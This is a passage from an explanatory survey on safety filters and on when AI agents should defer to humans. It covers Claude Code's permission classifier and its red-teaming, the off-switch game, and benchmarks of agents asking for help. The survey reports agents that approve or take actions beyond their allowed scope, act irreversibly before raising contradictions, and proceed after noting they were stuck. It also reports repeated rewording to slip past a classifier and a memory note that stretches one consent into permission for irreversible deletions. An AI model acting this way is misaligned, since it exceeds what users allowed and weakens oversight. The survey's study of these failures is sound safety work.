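When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If no user is present, it shuts down. The limit allows fewer chances for the repeated rewording that Bellay and colleagues described, but if each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one would.

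Apollo Research, an outside company, also spent two weeks testing the classifier for Anthropic on cases designed to defeat it. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on the test cases fell from 12% to 7%. On the cases Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate does not apply to ordinary use, where commands are rarely so hostile. It reports that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than human reviewers do, but still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

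An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code and two rival agents, Codex and Qwen Code. The filters approved 54%, 93% and 80% respectively of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. The reason was usually simple. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that it may delete only the user's own files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and had the filters judge the same actions again:

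| Filter | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Replacing the filter's model with a stronger one did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Stating the limits helped the agents more than it helped the filters. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. But the added sentences contained exactly the rules that Yang and colleagues used for marking, and few users would state their limits so completely.

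Unlike Sha's checker, a classifier of this kind is itself a large language model, so engineers cannot prove that it will catch any particular danger. They can only measure how often it catches dangers, and the result depends heavily on the test cases they choose.

### What filters miss

A filter can guard only against hazards that it represents and can perceive. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had asked for. One ran a tool to publish a project, but the tool also overwrote the source code. The other updated a database and also deleted three of its tables. Nothing in the text of either command revealed the damage. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in an isolated copy first and showing the filter what changed. This added about half a second to each command that the filter allowed. The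 method works for files and databases, but not for actions that can't be tried on a copy, such as giving a patient a dose of medicine.

Filters for machines that move among people have a similar problem. A driverless car's filter has to locate other vehicles, and Bloomfield and Rushby observe that this usually requires machine learning. The filter may then fail to detect the same lorry as the system it guards, so it also needs to be guarded by the simpler layers of protection that they recommend.

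False alarms also do harm, because they lead people to switch the filter off. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands will produce about 40 false alarms for each dangerous command, which it may still miss. Whether people put up with false alarms depends on how disruptive they are. According to Hobbs and colleagues, people tolerate lift doors that reopen for no reason, but one pilot warned that a single needless manoeuvre by an automatic ground-collision system would probably make pilots turn it off. The infusion monitor that switches below 11 breaths a minute would keep stopping the pump for a patient who normally breathes 10 times a minute in sleep, and a tired nurse might well disable it. People switch off other interruptions too. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the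 permission checks bypassed.

Finally, a series of harmless steps can add up to harm. If the infusion filter allows any increase of up to 5%, ten increases in a row can raise the dose by 63%. Designers can prevent this by having the filter track the total, as the water tank's shield tracks how long the valve has been open. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of commands as a single action for the same reason, and it has access to earlier commands from the session. But someone has to know which totals matter. Suppose an agent deletes an old customer table, which is harmless because last night's backup still contains it. The next day, in a separate session, the agent saves space by deleting all but the newest backup, which was made after the table was deleted. Each step looks routine, but together they permanently erase the table.

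## When should an agent ask a human instead of acting?

A safety filter checks an action using only the information its engineers gave it. An agent that asks a person can get information that neither it nor its filter has, but each question takes up that person's time. An infusion agent that asked a nurse about all 288 of its daily decisions would take up too much of the nurse's time to be useful.

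### The asking threshold

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, L the loss if it is, c the cost of asking, and d the human's *catch rate*, which is the share of dangerous proposals that the human blocks. If the agent acts without asking, its expected loss is pL. If it asks, it pays c for certain, and the human still lets through a share 1 − d of the dangerous proposals. Asking is better when

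c + p(1 − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > c / (dL)

Suppose the agent loses 500 points for a death, as before, and 2 for a call to the nurse. If the nurse catches every dangerous proposal, the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 2 / 500, or 0.4%. If the nurse catches only half, the threshold doubles to 0.8%, because each call prevents half as much harm. The infusion agent put the risk of raising the dose at 1% and the risk of holding it at 0.1%, so it should ask either nurse before raising the dose, but hold the dose without asking. A larger loss lowers the threshold, so if an irreversible action could lose the agent 50,000 points, it should ask a perfect reviewer even if the risk is only 0.005%.

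The downside of asking, c, has to include the harm done by waiting. For a car half a second from a collision, the delay alone can make c as large as L, and then no probability is high enough to justify asking.

The formula also assumes that the human never blocks a harmless action. Suppose the nurse wrongly blocks one harmless increase in ten, and each blocked increase would have been worth 6 points more than holding the dose. The threshold rises from 0.4% to about 0.5% for the nurse who catches everything, and from 0.8% to about 1% for the one who catches half.

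Finally, the formula compares asking only with acting, but the agent could also hold the dose. If holding is harmless and nurses raise no false alarms, asking a perfect nurse is better than holding until the risk reaches 67%. Asking a nurse who misses half the dangers is better than holding only up to a risk of about 1.6%, because above that the nurse is too likely to miss a fatal dose. That nurse is therefore worth asking only when the risk is between 0.8% and about 1.6%. Designers need a measured value of d to set these limits, and a later section reports what experimenters have found.

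### From rejecting a case to deferring to an expert

C. K. Chow derived this rule for machines that recognise characters, before there were autonomous agents. A machine that cannot tell whether a smudged digit is a 3 or an 8 can either guess or reject the digit, leaving it to a person. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and c for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c. This is the asking threshold with L and d both equal to 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c at 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the case.

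Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they usually aren't, and that the rule works badly when the estimates are far off. For example, the infusion agent that treats shallow breathing as impossible has a p of zero, so it never asks a human, however low the threshold.

Chow's machine also rejects a case because of its own doubts, without considering whether a person would do any better. *Learning to defer* adds the person's record. The engineers collect past cases with the right answer and the expert's answer, and train the system on both. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more answer the system can give. For each training case, the system tries to minimise

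−log P(right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

where P is the probability the system gives to each answer. The first term rewards the system for giving the right answer a high probability. The second rewards it for deferring, but only in cases the expert got right. After enough cases, the system defers when the expert is more likely than the system to be correct.

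Suppose the infusion agent is 70% likely to be right about a patient who breathes slowly while asleep. The nurse, who can go and look, is 95% likely to be right, so the agent defers. The agent may be only 65% likely to be right about whether a jagged oxygen signal is an artefact, but if the nurse is 60% likely to be right, the agent decides for itself. Under Chow's rule, the agent would be more likely to ask about the oxygen signal than the slow breathing, because it is less likely to be right about the signal. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) notes that the expert may have information the system lacks, and so can be more accurate than even the best possible system.

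The method needs many records of the expert's decisions and assumes the expert will keep performing as well as those records suggest. A nurse with twelve patients may miss things they would catch with two. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on how many cases each expert receives, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes over time.

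### Asking when more than one option is plausible

A household robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and sees a metal bowl and a plastic one. It has no record of an expert's answers to consult, and it can check what the speaker meant only by asking. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system built for such cases. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1. These scores are unreliable as probabilities, because language models are often confidently wrong.

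KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*. The engineers first collect 400 example situations in which they know the right option, and record the score the model gave that option. If they want the robot to succeed 85% of the time, the simplest version of the method sets the threshold at the 60th lowest of those 400 scores. The right option reached that threshold in 341 of the 400 examples, or just over 85%. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person which of them is right.

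Suppose the threshold is 0.2. The robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave if that bowl scores 0.9, but asks a human if the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, because both scores are above the threshold. For a task with many steps, Ren and colleagues record the lowest score among the correct steps in each example, so that the target applies to the whole task.

The right option is guaranteed to be among those kept at least as often as the target requires. If the person then always picks correctly, the robot's plan succeeds at least that often. This holds even with a poor language model, but the robot then asks for help more often. In the kitchen tests, the robot asked for help 67% of the time with its usual model. An analysis of the same task put the figure at 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list.

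A real robot sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of choosing the right plan 75% of the time. It did so in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with the same success rate asked at 72% of steps. In the kitchen, the target was 85% and the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time. It completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan and the robot can still fail while carrying it out, for example by dropping a bowl.

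The guarantee is also an average over situations like the 400 examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that new cases have to be interchangeable with the calibration cases, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a very different one. Like a chance constraint, the method also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. A robot could meet an 85% target even if all its failures involved the metal bowl and none involved the wrong kind of soda. Designers can set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but the robot will then ask for help more often.

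*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduced the number of questions by training the language model to give lower scores to wrong options that would otherwise pass the threshold. In a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes, with a 95% target, the model asked at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. Both versions succeeded 98.7% of the time. Questions fell proportionally less at higher targets, from 3.7% of steps to 1.0% with an 85% target but only from 14.4% to 13.3% with a 96% target.

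Some newer robots turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without choosing from a list of options. For these robots, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained a small extra network to predict how far the next movement would be from an expert's, in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The robot asks a human when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers ran whole practice tasks with each candidate value and counted the failures. They discarded any value whose failure count could plausibly have come from a robot that fails more often than the target rate. From the rest, they picked the value that led to the fewest questions.

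The robots met their target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings, and in the other they succeeded 78.9% of the time against a target of 80%. With one of the three underlying models, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, but the robot asked for help at 49% of its decisions. When it asked equally often at random moments, success was 65.5%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right moments. On long tasks the target was 40%, so a robot could meet it with statistical confidence and still fail more than half the time.

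When the robots stored the expert's corrections as examples for later tasks, they succeeded more often and asked for help less. But each update changes the robots' behaviour, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold, and the engineers must recalibrate it on fresh tasks. Agents that learn continually from a human's answers need a different kind of guarantee, which the next section explains.

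### The off-switch game

An agent may know exactly what an action will do and still not know whether the person wants it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot tries to do as well as possible for the human but can only estimate U.

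| The robot's move | Value if the human would press the switch | Value if the human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the infusion agent is considering a dose that would relieve a patient's pain but make them drowsy for an hour. The dose is worth +10 if the patient mainly wants relief, and −8 if they would rather stay alert for visiting family. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the patient wants relief. Giving the dose at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent asks, the patient accepts the dose only if they want relief, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

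The difference of 3.2 is the expected harm that the patient's refusal prevents. An agent certain that the patient wanted relief would expect 10 points whether it asked or not, so it would have no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other moves, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even though nobody has ordered it to.

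The agent has less reason to ask if the human makes mistakes. If the patient answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 6 − 9.2e, which is better than acting if e is below about 35%. But if the agent is 95% sure that the patient wants relief, it should ask only if the patient is wrong less than about 4% of the time, and if it is completely sure, it should not ask anyone who might be wrong.

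An agent is sometimes right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But an agent that is wrongly certain it knows better will override a competent adult by the same reasoning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off if it is too sure of what that human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not build agents on learned models that ignore their own uncertainty.

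The original game also assumes that asking carries no penalty. If asking the patient carried a penalty of 4 points, more than the 3.2 it gains, the agent would do better to give the dose. The game also assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

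| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is as likely to lose 5 points as to gain 3. A user with version 2.0 should agree, so the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The best agent therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

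In this example, the agent can solve the problem by telling the user which code it has. The user can then make every decision correctly, and the average rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. An infusion agent should likewise send the nurse its readings along with its question. But partial remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues also proved that in some games, giving the human more information or allowing limited communication makes the best agent ask less often.

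Other researchers have tried to make an agent accept correction from humans whether or not it is unsure what they want. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this by giving the agent several goals in a strict order of priority. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the relationship between human and agent as a game in which the agent does not try to learn the human's preferences.

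### Do language-model agents ask at the right moments?

Developers of language-model agents rarely calculate a threshold. They give the agent a tool for asking questions and rely on the model to decide when to use it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this by removing or blurring between three and five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for instance, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining "quick". An agent cannot guess the missing facts, but it can ask a simulated colleague who knows them. These are the results for the database tasks, counting a task as solved if the agent managed it at least once in three attempts:

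| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

Overlooking one fact is enough to fail a task, so the success rates make the models look worse at asking than they were. But even the best model overlooked nearly 40% of the missing facts, and almost half its questions were irrelevant. No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. All four models are now older ones, and training can improve this skill. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about the missing facts, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks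 of a kind it had not trained on.

Agents often can't see what is missing until they have started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent therefore has to keep checking for gaps as it works, but a question asked after an irreversible step comes too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three older models each attempted 100 sessions of office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

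*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one version, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were no more careful when the task would change something than when it only called for a report, although agents should be much readier to ask before making a change that nobody can undo.

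Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In other tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received this information and went ahead anyway, so better detection alone would not have prevented those failures.

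Models also ask less often when doing a task than when judging one. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on everyday requests, such as clearing generated files out of a downloads folder. Moving the files to the wastebasket is reasonable, but permanently deleting them requires permission. In one test, the models judged a proposed action, and in the other they carried out the task with tools. They could choose to ask the user in both, but all ten did so less often when carrying out the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the reason for the drop is unclear, but it resembles the gap that Chang and colleagues found between recognising a danger and avoiding it with a robot arm.

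Three students with AI experience set the standard for when a model should ask, though they often disagreed. When judging proposed actions, Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act in 40.3% of the cases where most of them thought it should hold back, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 54.8%. Models did much better with written rules. When a policy stated exactly which actions needed permission, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time, and nearly all their errors were unnecessary questions. A hospital could therefore calculate the asking threshold in advance and give the agent a rule such as "ask before any increase if the patient has had a sedative". Following such a rule is easier for the model than deciding for itself when to ask, but the rule covers only hazards that somebody has foreseen.

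The wording of the question also matters. When an agent asked whether it could go ahead and the user replied "Yes, go ahead with that action", the agent took the action 97.5% of the time. When the agent asked whether to act now or later, the same reply led to action in only a third of cases, because it didn't specify which.

An agent that asks at the right moments can stop doing so if it reads too much into a user's reply. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent checks with a user before deleting a small file, and the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note for future sessions that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", though the user had said nothing about irreversible actions. In terms of the asking threshold, the agent recorded L as small for every action when the user had judged it small for one file. A safer note would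 record only that the user does not want to confirm deleting files like that one.

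## Can an agent learn safely by asking for help?

An agent needs an estimate of an action's risk before it can compare that risk with a threshold. A new agent may have no estimate, and the usual way to get one is to try the action and see what happens. Learning theorists have therefore asked whether such an agent can learn a dangerous job without making a fatal mistake if it can ask someone who already knows the job. It can, but only under strong assumptions, and the number of questions it needs grows very quickly with the job's complexity.

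### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two identical-looking buttons. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. If the agent presses neither button, it misses the high reward, but it cannot experiment to learn which is which, because the first press is final.

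More computing power doesn't help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains why by imagining a second world that is the same except that the two actions have swapped effects. Before it acts, the agent has the same evidence in both worlds, so it will behave the same way in both, and any behavior that works in one will fail in the other.

Most theories of reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that somebody occasionally resets it to the start. Others judge the agent only on what it does after a mistake, so it gets a perfect score even if every action left to it is equally bad. Kosoy points out that such algorithms keep trying random actions and eventually fall into every trap they encounter. Designers could instead tell the agent in advance which actions are fatal, but only if they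 know which ones are. The remaining option is a *mentor*, a human whom the agent can ask what to do in its current situation.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model for mistakes that nobody can repair. At each step, the agent's payoff μ is the probability that it avoids catastrophe on that step, given that it has avoided catastrophe so far. Over T steps, the agent tries to maximise the product

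μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its probability of getting through the whole run.

Ordinary learning agents maximise the sum of their payoffs, which is a poor guide to avoiding catastrophe. Suppose one agent has a payoff of 0.999 on each of 1,000 steps, while another has a payoff of 1 on 999 steps and 0 on the last. Both sums are 999, but the first agent has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of avoiding catastrophe, or about 0.37, and the second has none. The product of the payoffs is also a demanding standard, because a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps requires a risk of only about one in 100,000 on each.

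The agent never sees its payoffs, because they are probabilities that can't be observed directly. A hospital, for example, learns whether a patient died but not how probable the death was. The agent learns only from the mentor, who answers each question with the action they would take. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. Plaut and his co-authors wanted both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer.

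They first proved that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. In an example of the worst case, situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, with no pattern from one section to the next. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the others, and about 450,000 of its guesses will be wrong. If each wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent has less than one chance in 10,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

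An agent can do much better if the mentor follows a pattern simple enough to learn. For example, if the mentor lowers the dose whenever breathing falls below a certain rate, the agent only has to find that rate. The agent also needs *local generalisation*, meaning that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using an answer from a situation at distance D adds a risk of at most L × D, where L is a fixed number. Local generalisation alone isn't enough, since it also holds in the patchwork.

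### Asking only when the situation is unfamiliar

With both assumptions, a fairly simple agent works. In the version that Plaut and colleagues give in the 2025 paper, the agent starts with a set of equally weighted candidate rules for what the mentor would do. By default, it chooses each action by a weighted lottery among the rules, and at random moments it asks the mentor and then divides the weight of every rule that predicted the wrong answer by about 2.7.

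Before acting, the agent also looks for the most similar past case in which the mentor chose the same action. If that case is close enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor says and stores the case. Suppose the infusion agent is about to hold the dose for a patient breathing 11 times a minute. It holds the dose if the nearest case in which the nurse chose to hold was at 11.2 breaths a minute, but asks the nurse if that case was at 14.

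The default behaviour limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If a difference of one breath a minute changes the risk by at most 0.002, and the agent accepts cases that differ from a familiar case by up to half a breath a minute, then each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, and twenty mistakes add at most 0.02.

The proof uses three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with a textbook learner that receives the right answer after every step and cannot make a fatal mistake. The first reduction turns this into a learner that receives the answer only when it asks. The second adds the familiarity check, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.

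An agent must do its job as well as avoid catastrophe, since an infusion agent that never gives painkiller avoids every overdose but leaves the patient in pain. The third reduction covers reward in general without changing the agent. It splits the agent's shortfall in reward relative to the mentor into two parts, one from getting into worse situations and one from choosing worse actions once there. The agent never sees payoffs, so its guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including "ending up somewhere the mentor would have avoided". Both parts of the shortfall are therefore small. This comparison also handles Heaven or Hell correctly, because it penalises an agent in Hell at every step for not being in Heaven with the mentor.

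### The price in questions

Over T steps, the agent's total regret grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the dimension of the state space, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The number of questions grows at the same rate. Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per step, on a scale where the reward for each step is between 0 and 1. The figures below ignore constants and a slowly growing logarithm:

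| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Average shortfall after a million steps | Steps needed to reduce it to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | A million |
| 4 | 0.25 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10³³ |

Suppose the infusion agent uses breathing rate, blood oxygen, pain score and current dose, so n is 4. At 288 decisions a day, one pump takes about nine and a half years to reach a million decisions, and the guarantee would still allow the agent to ask for help with about a quarter of them. With camera images, which contain thousands of numbers, the guarantee is practically useless.

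This happens because the agent needs a familiar case near every situation it might meet. If 10 cases are enough to cover a line, a square needs 100 and a ten-dimensional space needs 10 billion. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, but that starting the agent with past records could improve the figures considerably. A hospital, for example, has many such records.

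### A pessimist and a delegator

Two earlier agents decide when to ask for help by considering many possible models of the world and updating their belief in each as evidence comes in. They do not measure how similar situations are.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers its most probable models of the world, taking just enough of them to cover a set share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. To decide whether to ask a mentor for help, it samples a world model and a mentor model from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the action if that estimate beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

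Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad.

The proof considers any event, such as a patient's breathing stopping. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until that event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Observations made before the event can't rule this model out, because it predicts them as well as the true model does. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model among those it considers, so causing the event is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent will therefore do something else or ask the mentor.

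This is a possible answer to hazards that designers forgot, but β has to be extremely high. The agent's probability of breaking the precedent is at most (1 − β) / (c × w), where w is its initial belief in the true model and c × w is its initial belief in the doomed copy. If w and c are both 0.01, a β of 95% gives a limit of 500, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the limit to 1% takes a β of 99.9999%. The protection also covers only events that have never happened before, so it does not apply to an accident that has already happened once, and it discourages good new events as much as bad ones. Nobody can compute this agent's beliefs except for very simple sets of models, and the proof does not establish how long the agent will keep asking for help.

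Kosoy's delegating agent is closer to something a computer could run, because it chooses among a fixed, finite list of possible worlds. Each entry describes the world and how the adviser, Kosoy's name for the mentor, behaves in it. The agent picks an entry at random, weighted by its beliefs, and for a while follows the best policy for that world. Before each action, the agent checks whether the adviser might take the same action in every world the agent still considers possible. If not, it lets the adviser act.

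This adviser has to avoid every trap but can otherwise be mediocre, as long as they have some minimum chance of choosing the best action in each situation. The agent can end up much better than its adviser, and it asks few questions. Ignoring constants, if it plans about a million steps ahead, its average shortfall is about 0.03 after about 32 questions, whereas the agent in the first row of the table needs about 32,000.

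Those constants are large, however. Kosoy's limit on the shortfall includes the number of possible worlds raised to the power 1.5. With 100 worlds, this factor turns 0.03 into about 32, which is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. The agent would have to plan trillions of steps ahead before the limit fell below 1. The list of possible worlds must also include the real one, which is a demanding requirement.

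### Experiments on when to yield

Since the proofs cover mostly impractical agents, experiments are needed to show whether simpler methods work. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh, Plaut et al., 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and a robot arm. In each environment, a "novice" program had mastered an easier or different version of the task, and an "expert" program could do the real one. A third component, which had never worked with the expert before the test, chose which program was in control at each step, with a penalty for every step it gave to the expert.

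No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Handing over at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. One group of methods used a neural network to detect situations unlike those in training, much as the agent in Plaut and colleagues' theory is supposed to do. In 10 environments, these methods did significantly worse than handing over whenever the novice had low confidence in its choice.

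Better rules for handing over to an expert exist. When Danesh and colleagues trained the component that decides when to hand over on the real task with the real expert, results improved substantially in 10 environments. An agent would not normally have this information in advance, so the result shows how much room for improvement is left. In 15 environments, a component trained this way also learned more from the raw scene than from the novice's internal signals alone. They suggest that an agent trained only to work alone does not develop a useful sense of when it needs help.

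Direct training can help an agent learn when to ask for help, as it did for the smaller model that Trinh and colleagues trained. They gave the model 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. But an agent that notices a gap does not always ask about it. In 45% of one class of failures by Claude Opus 4.6, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

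Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tried the idea with real people and a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. The robot learned from recorded missions in simulation to predict how much progress it would make with and without help. It earned points for requests that led to progress and lost points for unnecessary ones. Twenty people each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions while also checking photographs of objects it had found. In one session it never asked for help, and in another it followed fixed rules for when to ask, such as after moving less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds.

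| | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload reported by the supervisor (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned requests were fewer and better timed, although more than a third still led to no useful help. The robot's usual problem was getting stuck, which a person can fix by sending it another way. Its training data contained many examples of robots getting stuck, but an agent cannot collect examples of fatal mistakes as freely.

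### How far the assumptions hold

Local generalisation is plausible for small differences. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, a good description of the situation would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know that description, but it must measure distances as if it did. That ability amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

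An agent can fail to ask for help when it should, as with the patient who takes 12 very shallow breaths a minute. The agent has seen hundreds of patients with the same readings, and the nurse approved a higher dose for many of them. It measures a distance of zero, so it does not ask. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant about the situation.

Caution may also be harder than skill to carry over to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares agents that imitate a safe teacher with agents that imitate one who ignores safety. The agents included a simulated drone and a language model doing customer service. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

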